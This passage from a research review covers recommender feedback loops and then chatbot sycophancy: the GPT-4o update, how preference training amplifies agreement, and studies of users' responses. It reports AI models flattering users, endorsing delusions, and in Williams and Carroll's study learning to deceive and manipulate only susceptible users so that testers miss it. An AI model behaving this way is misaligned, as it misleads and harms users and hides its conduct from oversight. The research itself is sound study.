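Later work supports the result but questions how it was measured. *T-RECS* (2021), a simulation tool, reproduced it from the published description alone, so a programming error is unlikely to explain it. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) points out that Chaney and colleagues paired each user with whoever the recommender currently considered most similar, and that these pairs change whenever it retrains. When users were paired by their true tastes instead, not every recommender made them more alike than the ideal one did. Chaney and colleagues had also paired users at random, which avoids this problem, and all four recommenders still produced too much overlap. The evidence that recommenders make the whole population more alike therefore looks stronger than the evidence that they make similar users more alike.

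In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) dropped the assumption of fixed tastes and asked when the loop runs to an extreme. In their simulation, a user's interest in an item is a number. She clicks on the item half the time when her interest is 0, 73 percent of the time when it is 1 and 27 percent of the time when it is −1. Suppose her interest rises by 0.01 each time she clicks on the item and falls by 0.01 each time she ignores it. When her interest is 1, each showing then raises it by 0.01 × (0.73 − 0.27) on average, or about 0.005. When it is −1, each showing lowers it by the same amount on average, so in both cases her interest tends to move further from zero.

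Jiang and colleagues call the process *weakly degenerate* if her interest keeps reaching values arbitrarily far from where it began, and *strongly degenerate* if it also never comes back. They prove that, for an item the system keeps showing forever, weak degeneracy requires only that her interest always has some chance of rising further when it is above a certain level and of falling further when it is below that level. Strong degeneracy follows if the steps also have a maximum size and the average push outward never fades at the extremes.

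Under these conditions the recommender only controls how fast the narrowing happens. Jiang and colleagues simulated five recommenders that each showed a user 5 of 100 items at a time, and all but the one that chose at random quickly narrowed to five favourites. A recommender given the user's exact interests narrowed faster than two that had to learn them by trial and error, so better prediction made the problem worse. Adding a little random noise to its ranking sped up the narrowing further, because the recommender came across items whose appeal grew faster, but a lot of noise slowed it down. The best protection was to keep exploring at random and keep adding new items at a steady rate. In a fixed catalogue some item must recur forever, whereas in a growing one the system can limit how often it shows each item. These results all assume that clicking on an item increases a user's interest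 in it, and they don't show whether real tastes behave that way.

More recent simulations start from real records. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) used purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 Last.fm users. Its simulated users follow a recommendation with a fixed probability and otherwise choose for themselves, and the recommender retrains periodically. At the end of the simulation, users who had followed more recommendations could have more varied consumption than those who had followed fewer. But each user's variety fell over time with every recommender tested. Comparing users only at the end could therefore give the impression that recommendations broaden people's choices.

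It is less clear that the recommender caused the fall. How often users followed recommendations mainly affected the level of variety, not its decline. When the simulated users chose for themselves, 80 percent of the items they considered were already popular, either with all users or with the user choosing. People who choose this way may narrow their range even without a recommender.

### Popularity rankings and extreme news

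A ranking that counts likes and shares as well as clicks gives more influence to people who like and share a lot. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues built a small news site to study the consequences in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026). Each page listed ten articles about one event, two from each of five political positions between extreme left and extreme right. Participants clicked on one article and could then like or share it.

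To measure habits, the researchers first showed 432 people the articles in random order. Moving an article up one place increased its clicks by about 9 percent, so an article would get roughly twice as many clicks in first place as in tenth. People favoured articles that matched their own views. Those with extreme views liked or shared about half the articles they clicked on, compared with 30 to 40 percent for everyone else.

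Another 1,534 people then used rankings that changed as visitors made their choices. One version counted only clicks and showed everyone the same list. The other kept separate lists for left, centre and right, and gave an article 1 point for a click and another 100 for a like or share. Under that rule, a click by someone who shares half the time is worth 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 51 points on average. A click by someone who shares 35 percent of the time is worth 36, so the first user, who is more extreme, has about 40 percent more influence on the next visitor's list.

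Clicks on extreme articles from the user's own side rose by about 20 percent among both left- and right-leaning users with the personalised version that rewarded engagement, mostly replacing clicks on centrist articles. Centrist articles ranked 2.4 on average in the shared list but 5.5 in the list for right-leaning users, where extreme-right articles moved up from 7.7 to 3.2. The gap between what the left and the right read widened on vaccination, immigration and climate change but not on gender policy. Centrist users' choices did not change significantly.

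The experiment can't separate the effects of personalisation and rewarding engagement, because participants saw either both or neither. D'Ignazi and colleagues varied them separately only in simulations, where each one increased extreme consumption and polarisation, and personalisation had the stronger effect. The simulations predicted the human results well, which lends these findings some support. A bonus of 100 is also extreme, even compared with the extra weight that Twitter's published code gave to replies. The experiment measured what people clicked on, which may have little effect on what they believe.

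### Whether real platforms narrow what people consume

Recommenders can narrow consumption by making each person's choices less varied or by making everyone choose the same things, and one can happen without the other. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) imagine four users who each consume a different item, A, B, C or D. If a recommender leads all of them to consume A and B, each person's consumption becomes more varied while the group's becomes less varied.

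Their own experiment, on Spotify, found the reverse. In spring 2019, 852,937 subscribers who had never streamed a podcast there saw ten podcast suggestions. For some, an algorithm picked the podcasts based on their music history, and the rest saw podcasts popular with people of their age, gender and country. Personalisation raised podcast streams by 29 percent. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, the variety of categories per person was 11.5 percent lower with personalisation, while variety across users was 6 percent higher. The figure for individuals does not isolate the effect of personalisation on each listener, because personalisation also drew in people who would not otherwise have listened, and they may have narrower interests.

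Holtz and colleagues contrast this with a field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, in which a recommender left each person's choices as varied as before, or more so, but reduced variety across users. They also cite an experiment by Claussen and others in which personalisation narrowed what individuals consumed, even in parts of a website that were not personalised.

In the largest recent test, updating the recommender spread recommendations and viewing more widely across titles. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, divided about 8.6 million Netflix subscribers between a frozen version of the recommender and one that received every update over 60 days in early 2025. They measured concentration by summing the squares of each title's share of the total, so ten equally popular titles score 0.1 and a single title with the whole audience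 scores 1. The updates lowered this score by 5.7 percent for recommendations and 1.2 percent for plays. Subscribers with the updated version played 1.2 percent more distinct titles and watched for 0.37 percent longer.

Aridor and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix, explain this by popularity bias. When a recommender has too little data to predict whether a lesser-known title suits someone, it recommends a hit instead. A better algorithm needs less data before it can recommend the lesser-known one. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), also from Netflix, estimates that ranking by popularity would cut engagement by 12 percent and make consumption less diverse.

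Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what the studies compared. Spotify and Netflix tested more precise personalisation against cruder recommendations, and both found that it spread consumption across more of the catalogue. Lee and Hosanagar compared a recommender with no recommender. Recommenders may concentrate demand, but better ones may concentrate it less. These tests don't settle the long-run question that the simulations raise, because Spotify's suggestions stayed fixed for the two weeks and 60 days is a short time to observe a feedback loop.

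Improvements to Netflix's recommendation algorithm mostly helped moderately popular titles. The least popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing, because titles that few people have watched generate too little data for even a good algorithm to match them to viewers.

### Showing some items at random

A platform can get the missing data by showing people items it would not otherwise have picked. Engineers call this *exploration*. If the site with two articles put them in random order on each visit, each article would appear on top in about 500 of the 1,000 visits and second in the rest, and would collect about 50 + 20 = 70 clicks. The site's operators could then see that the articles were about equally good.

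Random order serves users poorly when some items are much worse than others, so the site might randomise one visit in ten and rank by clicks the rest of the time. Out of 1,000 visits, the 100 random ones would bring each article about 7 clicks. The comparison would be fair but slow.

Exploring where the system is most uncertain is less wasteful. Suppose 100 of 1,000 viewers finished one video and 1 of 10 finished a newer one. Both have a completion rate of 10 percent, but the newer video's true rate could easily be 2 percent or 30 percent. Thompson sampling draws a plausible rate at random for each video and ranks the videos by the draws. The newer video sometimes gets a high draw and is shown to more people. If few of them finish it, its range of plausible rates shrinks and it stops getting high draws.

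Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, tested exploration on a short-video platform with billions of users. They explain that companies tend to undervalue exploration because ordinary A/B tests show its drawbacks but hide its benefit. Both groups of users in such a test draw on the same catalogue, so when the exploring group discovers a good new video, the other group gets it too. Su and colleagues therefore divided the videos as well as the users, for instance by giving 5 percent of users access to only 5 percent of the catalogue.

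In one half of this experiment, the platform reserved some slots for new and little-seen videos. Once a video had received a set number of positive responses, it lost access to those slots and had to compete with everything else. Su and colleagues counted only the positive responses that came after that point. Over three months, about 50 percent more videos passed 10,000 of these responses than in the half without reserved slots, and the increase was about the same at 10 million. The platform had therefore found future hits as well as niche videos through exploration.

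To test whether users benefit from a larger selection, the researchers hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. This evidence is indirect, because hiding random videos is not quite the opposite of discovering new ones. A version of Thompson sampling provided more direct evidence. Over six weeks, it increased the number of satisfied users, and people responded positively to 1.25 percent more topics. Satisfaction was measured using a model's predictions of survey answers. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023) reports that reserving a slot for new content slightly reduced engagement in the short term and encouraged creators to upload more.

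### Weighting clicks by the chance of being seen

Developers can also correct the data they already have. Suppose a system shows article A to 80 percent of 1,000 visitors and article B to 20 percent, choosing at random who sees which, and 10 percent of those who see either article click on it. A gets 80 clicks and B gets 20. If the developer divides each count by the chance that a visitor saw the article, the results are 80/0.8 = 100 and 20/0.2 = 100, and the articles are level. When the chance varies between visitors, the developer weights each click separately:

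$$\hat{v} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{c_j}{p_j}$$

Here N is the number of visitors, $c_j$ is 1 if visitor j clicked on the item and 0 otherwise, and $p_j$ is the chance that the system showed her the item. If a fraction v of people would click on the item when they see it, a visitor who sees it with probability p clicks with probability pv, and dividing by p recovers v.

The same method corrects for position. In the original example, an article in second place gets 40 percent as many clicks as it would on top, so each of its clicks counts as 1/0.4 = 2.5 clicks. Its 40 new clicks become 100, and the totals are 106 and 105. The site has to swap articles between the two places at random for a while to learn the 40 percent figure.

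Weighting becomes unreliable when an article has only a small chance of being seen. If only 10 of the 1,000 visitors see article B, each click counts as 100. If B's true click rate is 10 percent, there is a 35 percent chance that none of the ten visitors will click, which would make the estimate zero. Two clicks would make B look twice as good as it is. A developer can cap the weights to make the estimates more stable, but this brings back some of the bias. If B has no chance of being seen, weighting cannot help because there are no clicks to multiply. Weighting therefore requires some exploration and a log of what the system showed and how likely it was to show it.

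In a preliminary test on their simulated users, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could make choices both less uniform and more valuable to users. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) argues more generally that a recommender escapes the loop if it estimates how people would respond if the system deliberately showed them an item, and not just how responses correlate with past recommendations.

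### Diversity rules

A platform can instead set rules for the mix of items on a page, such as a limit of two videos per creator or a score deduction for items that resemble those above them. Suppose two dramas score 0.90 and 0.88 and a comedy scores 0.85. With a deduction of 0.1 for repeating a genre, the second drama drops to 0.78 and the comedy moves into second place.

Such rules change only the final list, so they are easy to add but don't correct the scores. A place reserved for comedy still goes to the comedy with the best record, and an excellent comedy with no record stays hidden. Someone also has to decide which kinds of variety count, and a page with many genres may still contain nothing by a new creator.

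### How often anyone has tested the remedies

Researchers have proposed many such corrections but have seldom tried them in a running loop. Stoecker and colleagues searched for studies that tested a remedy in a simulation with repeated retraining or on live users. Of the 347 papers they screened, 24 qualified, two of which were not about recommenders. Fourteen used only simulations, seven used only live A/B tests and three used both. Five of the 24 reweighted the data, and two of those included live users.

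Many of the 347 papers did not propose a remedy, so 24 out of 347 overstates the neglect. An earlier survey of work on popularity bias, which Stoecker and colleagues cite, is a better guide. Of its 127 studies, 115 relied on fixed data without updating the model. A fixed dataset can't show what people would have done with a different list, or whether a correction still works after the model is retrained. In some simulations, remedies that worked at first failed after many rounds.

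Even the live tests often didn't measure bias. Of the seven studies that used only A/B tests, six reported only performance, such as click rates. Those results show that a remedy doesn't hurt performance too much, but a remedy could raise clicks and still leave most of the catalogue unseen.

A live test can also change the system it is meant to evaluate. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that used sleep reminders to try to reduce late-night use. Late-night engagement rose by 14.75 percent instead. The recommender learned from the extra activity and adjusted what it showed, and the increase lasted for weeks after the reminders stopped.

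## User approval and flattery in chatbots

A recommender can only choose among existing videos, whereas a chatbot writes each answer for the person who asked. If users reward agreement, a chatbot can agree with them on any subject, even when they are wrong. Researchers use *sycophancy* to mean a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

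On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model for many of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company clearly saw the problem. That night its staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version.

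OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several rewards at once, which reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, which probably increased the sycophancy further. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also increased it. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI's account doesn't separate their effects.

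A small change in the weights of two conflicting rewards can have a large effect on a model's behavior. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and the reward from users' ratings scores the flattering answer 1 higher. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, the frank answer's combined score is higher by 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.04. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering answer's score is higher by 0.09. A model that starts out giving each answer half the time, and is trained with β at 0.05, will be frank 69 percent of the time with the first set of weights and 14 percent with the second. These numbers are invented, but the example shows how a signal that is usually informative could lead a model to flatter users.

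OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. Its automated tests looked good, but none of the required ones measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the test results and released the model because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

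The New York Times has since reported that one of those signals was how often users came back. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises the newspaper's investigation, which reported that a candidate known internally as "HH" won the A/B tests on this measure. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic, but managers approved it anyway. OpenAI, however, says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. In both accounts, staff had doubts but the company trusted its measurements of users.

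In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Return visits are a longer-term signal than a thumbs up, but if the Times is right, they also favoured the flattering model. OpenAI would therefore need some other measure of satisfaction, such as asking users weeks later whether the advice they took was good.

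OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some models early, and give more weight to testers' impressions. Its most important commitment was to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, because that rule could have stopped this update.

The Decoder reports that daily and weekly return rates became key measures of ChatGPT's success. In October 2025, OpenAI brought back a warmer tone because users missed the friendliness of GPT-4o, and it aimed to increase daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

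Training a chatbot to be warmer may also make it more sycophantic, even if nobody rewards agreement directly. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compares ordinary models with versions trained to be warm. The models answered each question both with and without a wrong belief from the user, such as "I think the answer is X". The paper measures sycophancy by how much the error rate rose when the user's belief was included, because a model that is wrong both times doesn't know the answer. Training for warmth can make that rise larger.

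### How a slight preference for agreement grows

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show why a slight preference among raters should produce such a noticeable change. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out the mathematics in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, starting from the preference-training formula given earlier, which multiplies each answer's probability by its exponentiated reward.

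Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user, and suppose that every agreeing answer earns a reward Δ higher than every answer that corrects her. Training pressure, k, is the inverse of β, the price of moving away from the starting model. After training, the share of agreeing answers is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{k\Delta}}{p\,e^{k\Delta} + 1 - p}$$

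If the starting model agrees 30 percent of the time and the reward gap is 0.5, agreement rises to 41 percent at a pressure of 1 and to 76 percent at a pressure of 4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.5 means that raters choose the agreeing answer over the correction 62 percent of the time. A modest preference for agreement among raters can therefore turn a model that mostly corrects people into one that mostly agrees with them.

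The growth in agreement also depends on how often the starting model agrees with users. If it agreed 1 percent of the time, the same gap would raise that to only 7 percent at a pressure of 4. A model that rarely changes its answer to match the user's view produces very few agreeing answers for training to amplify.

In practice, agreeing answers don't all earn the same reward. Shapira and colleagues prove a general result that allows for this. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and let r be its reward. The change in the rate of agreement is

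$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(A,\, e^{kr}\right)}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{kr}\right]}$$

with the covariance and the average both taken over the starting model's answers. The denominator is always positive, so agreement rises exactly when agreeing answers tend to have higher exponentiated rewards. When the pressure is low, it is enough to compare the average reward of agreeing answers with the average reward of corrections.

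Average rewards can be a poor guide at higher pressure, because training increasingly favours the few answers with the highest rewards. Suppose every correction earns 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, earns 1.5. Agreeing answers then earn only 0.15 on average, and at a pressure of 1 agreement falls from 30 percent to 26 percent. At a pressure of 4 it rises to 71 percent, nearly all of it in the charming style. A developer who tested a lightly trained version would wrongly conclude that the reward discourages sycophancy in the more heavily trained model that users eventually get.

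The reward gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Comparisons between two agreeing answers can teach the reward model which is better written, but not whether to agree. A rater may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because she shares the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes make the bias strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They haven't tested this, but if they are right, chatbots trained on thumbs-up ratings would be especially prone to the bias, since the person who asked the question nearly always gives the rating.

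Researchers tested reward models that anyone can download. They took factual questions, added a wrong suggestion from the user, and generated 64 answers that accepted the suggestion and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score.

The researchers then tested whether this gap predicts the effect of selecting for reward. For each prompt, they drew several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest score. Drawing more answers made the chosen one more likely to be sycophantic where the reward models had favoured agreement, and less likely where they had favoured correction. The model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before. The experiments support the theory, but these reward models favoured correction on most prompts, so preference training should often reduce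 sycophancy.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{k}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{kr}$ over the starting model's agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the same average over its corrections. In the example with a fixed gap of 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 at any pressure and agreement stays at 30 percent. In the example with the charming answers, no penalty is needed at a pressure of 1, and one of 0.43 is needed at a pressure of 4.

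They prove that, of all the models that agree with users no more than the starting model does, this penalty produces the one closest to the result of ordinary preference training. The penalty doesn't change the relative probabilities of different corrections, or of different agreeing answers, so the model keeps what it learned from raters about clarity or tone. A larger penalty would also keep agreement from rising, but would move the model further from what raters wanted.

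The penalty is harder to apply than to derive, because during training the developer needs to know which users are mistaken and needs software that can detect when an answer endorses the mistake. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a neutral answer can be hard to tell from mild support. A model trained against an unreliable detector might also learn to exploit its errors, much as Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a similar signal from the reward when choosing the best of several answers and found that sycophancy fell.

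The penalty only keeps a model at its starting level of sycophancy, so it would do little good if the starting model were already as sycophantic as the finished one.

### Which stage of training is responsible

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that this was usually the case in three families of small open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3). The models' developers have published versions from successive stages of training, so outsiders can see when sycophancy appears. A model first learns to predict text, then learns to imitate example answers (*instruction tuning*), and then goes through preference training. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 then went through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

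Yang and colleagues used three tests. One measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in mathematics or medicine when the user objected. Another measured how often it agreed with the opinions of a user who had described their background and beliefs. The third counted personal-advice answers that validated the user, avoided direct guidance or accepted a questionable premise. All scores are percentages, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

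| Test | Model | Before preference training | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | SmolLM3 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with user's opinions | SmolLM3 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Personal advice | SmolLM3 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
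| | OLMo 3 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Across all nine, the average increase was only 0.3 points. The models were about as sycophantic before preference training as they were at the end. The largest later increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came from the stage with checkable answers. This is odd because the reward in that stage doesn't depend on anyone's approval.

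Instruction tuning had a bigger effect on personal advice, where scores rose from 41–53 percent to 75–84 percent. To look for the cause in the training data, Yang and colleagues found a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguishes agreeing from disagreeing answers, then measured how strongly each dataset produced it. Instruction-tuning data and preference data scored about the same per example in two of the three families. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples during instruction tuning, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family came from that stage. Preference data also pushed the models somewhat toward agreement, because the preferred answers scored higher on average than the rejected ones in all three families.

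These results are compatible with the theory. Shapira and colleagues explain how preference training changes a model on a given prompt, and their reward models favoured agreement on some prompts and correction on more, so one would expect a mixture of rises and falls. A model that already agrees most of the time also has little room to agree more often. With the same gap of 0.5 and a pressure of 1, a model that agrees 92 percent of the time, as SmolLM3 did on opinions, would rise only to 95 percent.

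Human preferences may also have reached these models before preference training began. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the instruction-tuning data came from leading commercial models, which had gone through preference training. If those models had learned to flatter from their raters, the open models could have learned it by imitating them. Researchers can't tell from the open recipes whether this happened, because the companies haven't published theirs.

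None of the three developers trained on ratings from live users, which OpenAI had added to GPT-4o's training. OpenAI's account fits the pattern in the table well. Its existing rewards had restrained sycophancy, as preference training did for SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 when users objected to a correct answer, and the model changed noticeably after the company added users' ratings. The evidence against preference training in general is therefore weak. The case against unfiltered user approval remains plausible, but it is based mainly on one company's description of one release.

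### Raters, AI judges and user profiles

If raters' preferences were the main cause, the answers they chose should be noticeably more agreeable than the ones they rejected, especially when the user was wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta tested this on three large sets of human comparisons in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). A language model judged whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one.

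| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers playing the part of the user | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is slight, and in each dataset the two answers most often agreed with the user equally. The preference is often strongest where agreement is appropriate, such as when the user's factual claim is correct. A model trained on such data could still learn to agree with users in general, because it is rewarded for agreeing when they are correct.

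Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to live feedback, and its voters strongly favoured answers that agreed with people who were wrong about a moral or personal matter. This is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about users who rate answers to their own prompts. But it is far from a test of the conjecture, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and instructions, and the crowd workers preferred agreement more strongly overall. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also didn't train any models on these comparisons, so the size of the gaps doesn't show how sycophantic models trained on them would be.

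A developer could replace human raters with an AI judge, but the judge's instructions can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues screened for values likely to make a judge favour sycophancy and picked 20, including supportiveness and social harmony. They then asked a language model, without mentioning sycophancy, to write a scoring guide for each value. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

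They then trained a small Llama model against each guide, and against an opposite guide that discouraged the same value. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for those trained on the opposites. The gap had grown steadily from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps. This shows that the mechanism can work, but not how common it is, because the researchers had chosen the values for that purpose. When they chose values at random, the effects went in both directions.

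The largest effect in the study required no training. Fourteen models received a message containing a claim that might deserve a challenge, sometimes preceded by a one-paragraph profile of the user. The profile raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message.

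The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. Even without a profile, long conversations about a person's life raised agreement a little, including when someone else was asking. Equally long conversations about mathematics, science and coding slightly lowered it. The users were artificial and the messages were written to invite agreement, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. The results still support OpenAI's suspicion that memory can make sycophancy worse. A company could train a model carefully and then undo some of the benefit by giving it information about the user.

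### How much people like being agreed with

The preference for agreement looks stronger when people talk to a chatbot about their own lives. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases.

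The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the Reddit readers that they were at fault. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in eight rounds of live chat. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot were 25 percent more convinced that they were right and 10 percent less willing to apologise or make amends than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. It made no significant difference to these judgements whether the reply had a warm or neutral tone, or whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI.

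Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Fortune (2026) reports a 13 percent difference in willingness to return. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to fix sycophancy because it brings users back.

That 13 percent is the difference between a flattering chatbot and a disapproving one, not between flattery and balanced advice. According to the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the researchers told the comparison chatbot in the live chat to be polite and empathetic but to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Many people would rather not return to an adviser who has already decided against them, and some would have been right not to, because these were real disputes in which the user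 may not have been at fault. Given that alternative, a difference of 13 percent is fairly modest.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose which they would most like to keep talking to. Just over half (54.6 percent) chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

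People may also recognise that a challenge does them good and still avoid it. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) reports that Braden Hall and William Hart asked 438 people to discuss a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One supported the user's view, another questioned it, and the third was a popular model with its default settings. Participants enjoyed the supportive chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more thoughtful messages. This is the two-selves problem from the discussion of feeds, since people's considered judgement favoured a different chatbot from the one they were keener to use again. The default model had about the same effects as the supportive one, which suggests that ordinary chatbots were already closer to flattery than to challenge.

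Lee points out that the experiment covered one conversation on one subject, and that people can feel they have learned something without making a better decision. Someone who needs comfort after a bad day may also be right to want support, but a thumbs up from that person looks the same as one from someone who wants permission for a mistake they are about to make.

Flattery can persist in chatbots that learn from user ratings even if users don't prefer it, because they may not notice it. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 students two faulty machine-learning programs to repair, each with a different chatbot. One chatbot accepted the students' misconceptions and the other corrected them. With the chatbot that agreed, students did significantly worse, kept more of their mistaken beliefs and relied more often on unhelpful advice. Yet they rated both chatbots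 equally helpful and reliable, and 71 percent noticed no difference between them. The sample was small, but those ratings would have given a developer no reason to prefer the chatbot that corrected mistakes.

Users who notice a difference between chatbots may misjudge which one is biased. PsyPost reports that participants in experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and chatbots that disagreed with them as biased. Asking users to rate a chatbot for fairness instead of enjoyment would therefore not solve the problem of flattery.

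People who like and trust a chatbot don't necessarily do what it recommends. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a real donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. Participants found the chatbots more trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human advisers, but donations were the same in all three groups. The study did not compare more and less sycophantic chatbots. Still, Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they intended to do about a conflict, and actual behaviour may change less.

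### Learning which users to manipulate

In principle, a model trained on approval could also learn to please different people in different ways. The formula for preference training defines the best-rewarded mix of answers separately for each prompt. If a conversation shows that the user responds well to manipulation, training can make the model manipulative in similar conversations and leave it unchanged elsewhere.

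In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train models on feedback from simulated users, in settings that resembled practical uses of chatbots. The models reliably learned extreme ways of earning approval, including manipulation and deception. Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

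Manipulation that targets only a few susceptible users would be easy to miss. Suppose users give honest answers a thumbs up half the time, but the 2 percent who are susceptible give manipulative answers a thumbs up 90 percent of the time. Manipulating only those users would raise overall approval by 0.8 percentage points, which would look like an ordinary improvement. A tester who read 100 random conversations would find two manipulative ones on average, and would have a 13 percent chance of finding none. A tester who only posed as users who aren't susceptible would never find any.

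The experiment came out six months before the GPT-4o update and was an early warning about the same source of feedback. But its simulated users responded as the researchers had designed them to, while real users vary more and can complain in public. Unlike the models in the experiment, OpenAI's updated model became sycophantic with users in general, which is why the company noticed within days.

A New York Times investigation found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI, cites research by Moore and others which found that users tended to keep talking when the chatbot endorsed their delusions, gave them grand significance or misrepresented its own abilities. This is a correlation, and people with strong delusions may both talk longer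 and draw more endorsement. A reward model trained on conversation length would score the endorsements highly whether or not they caused people to keep talking.

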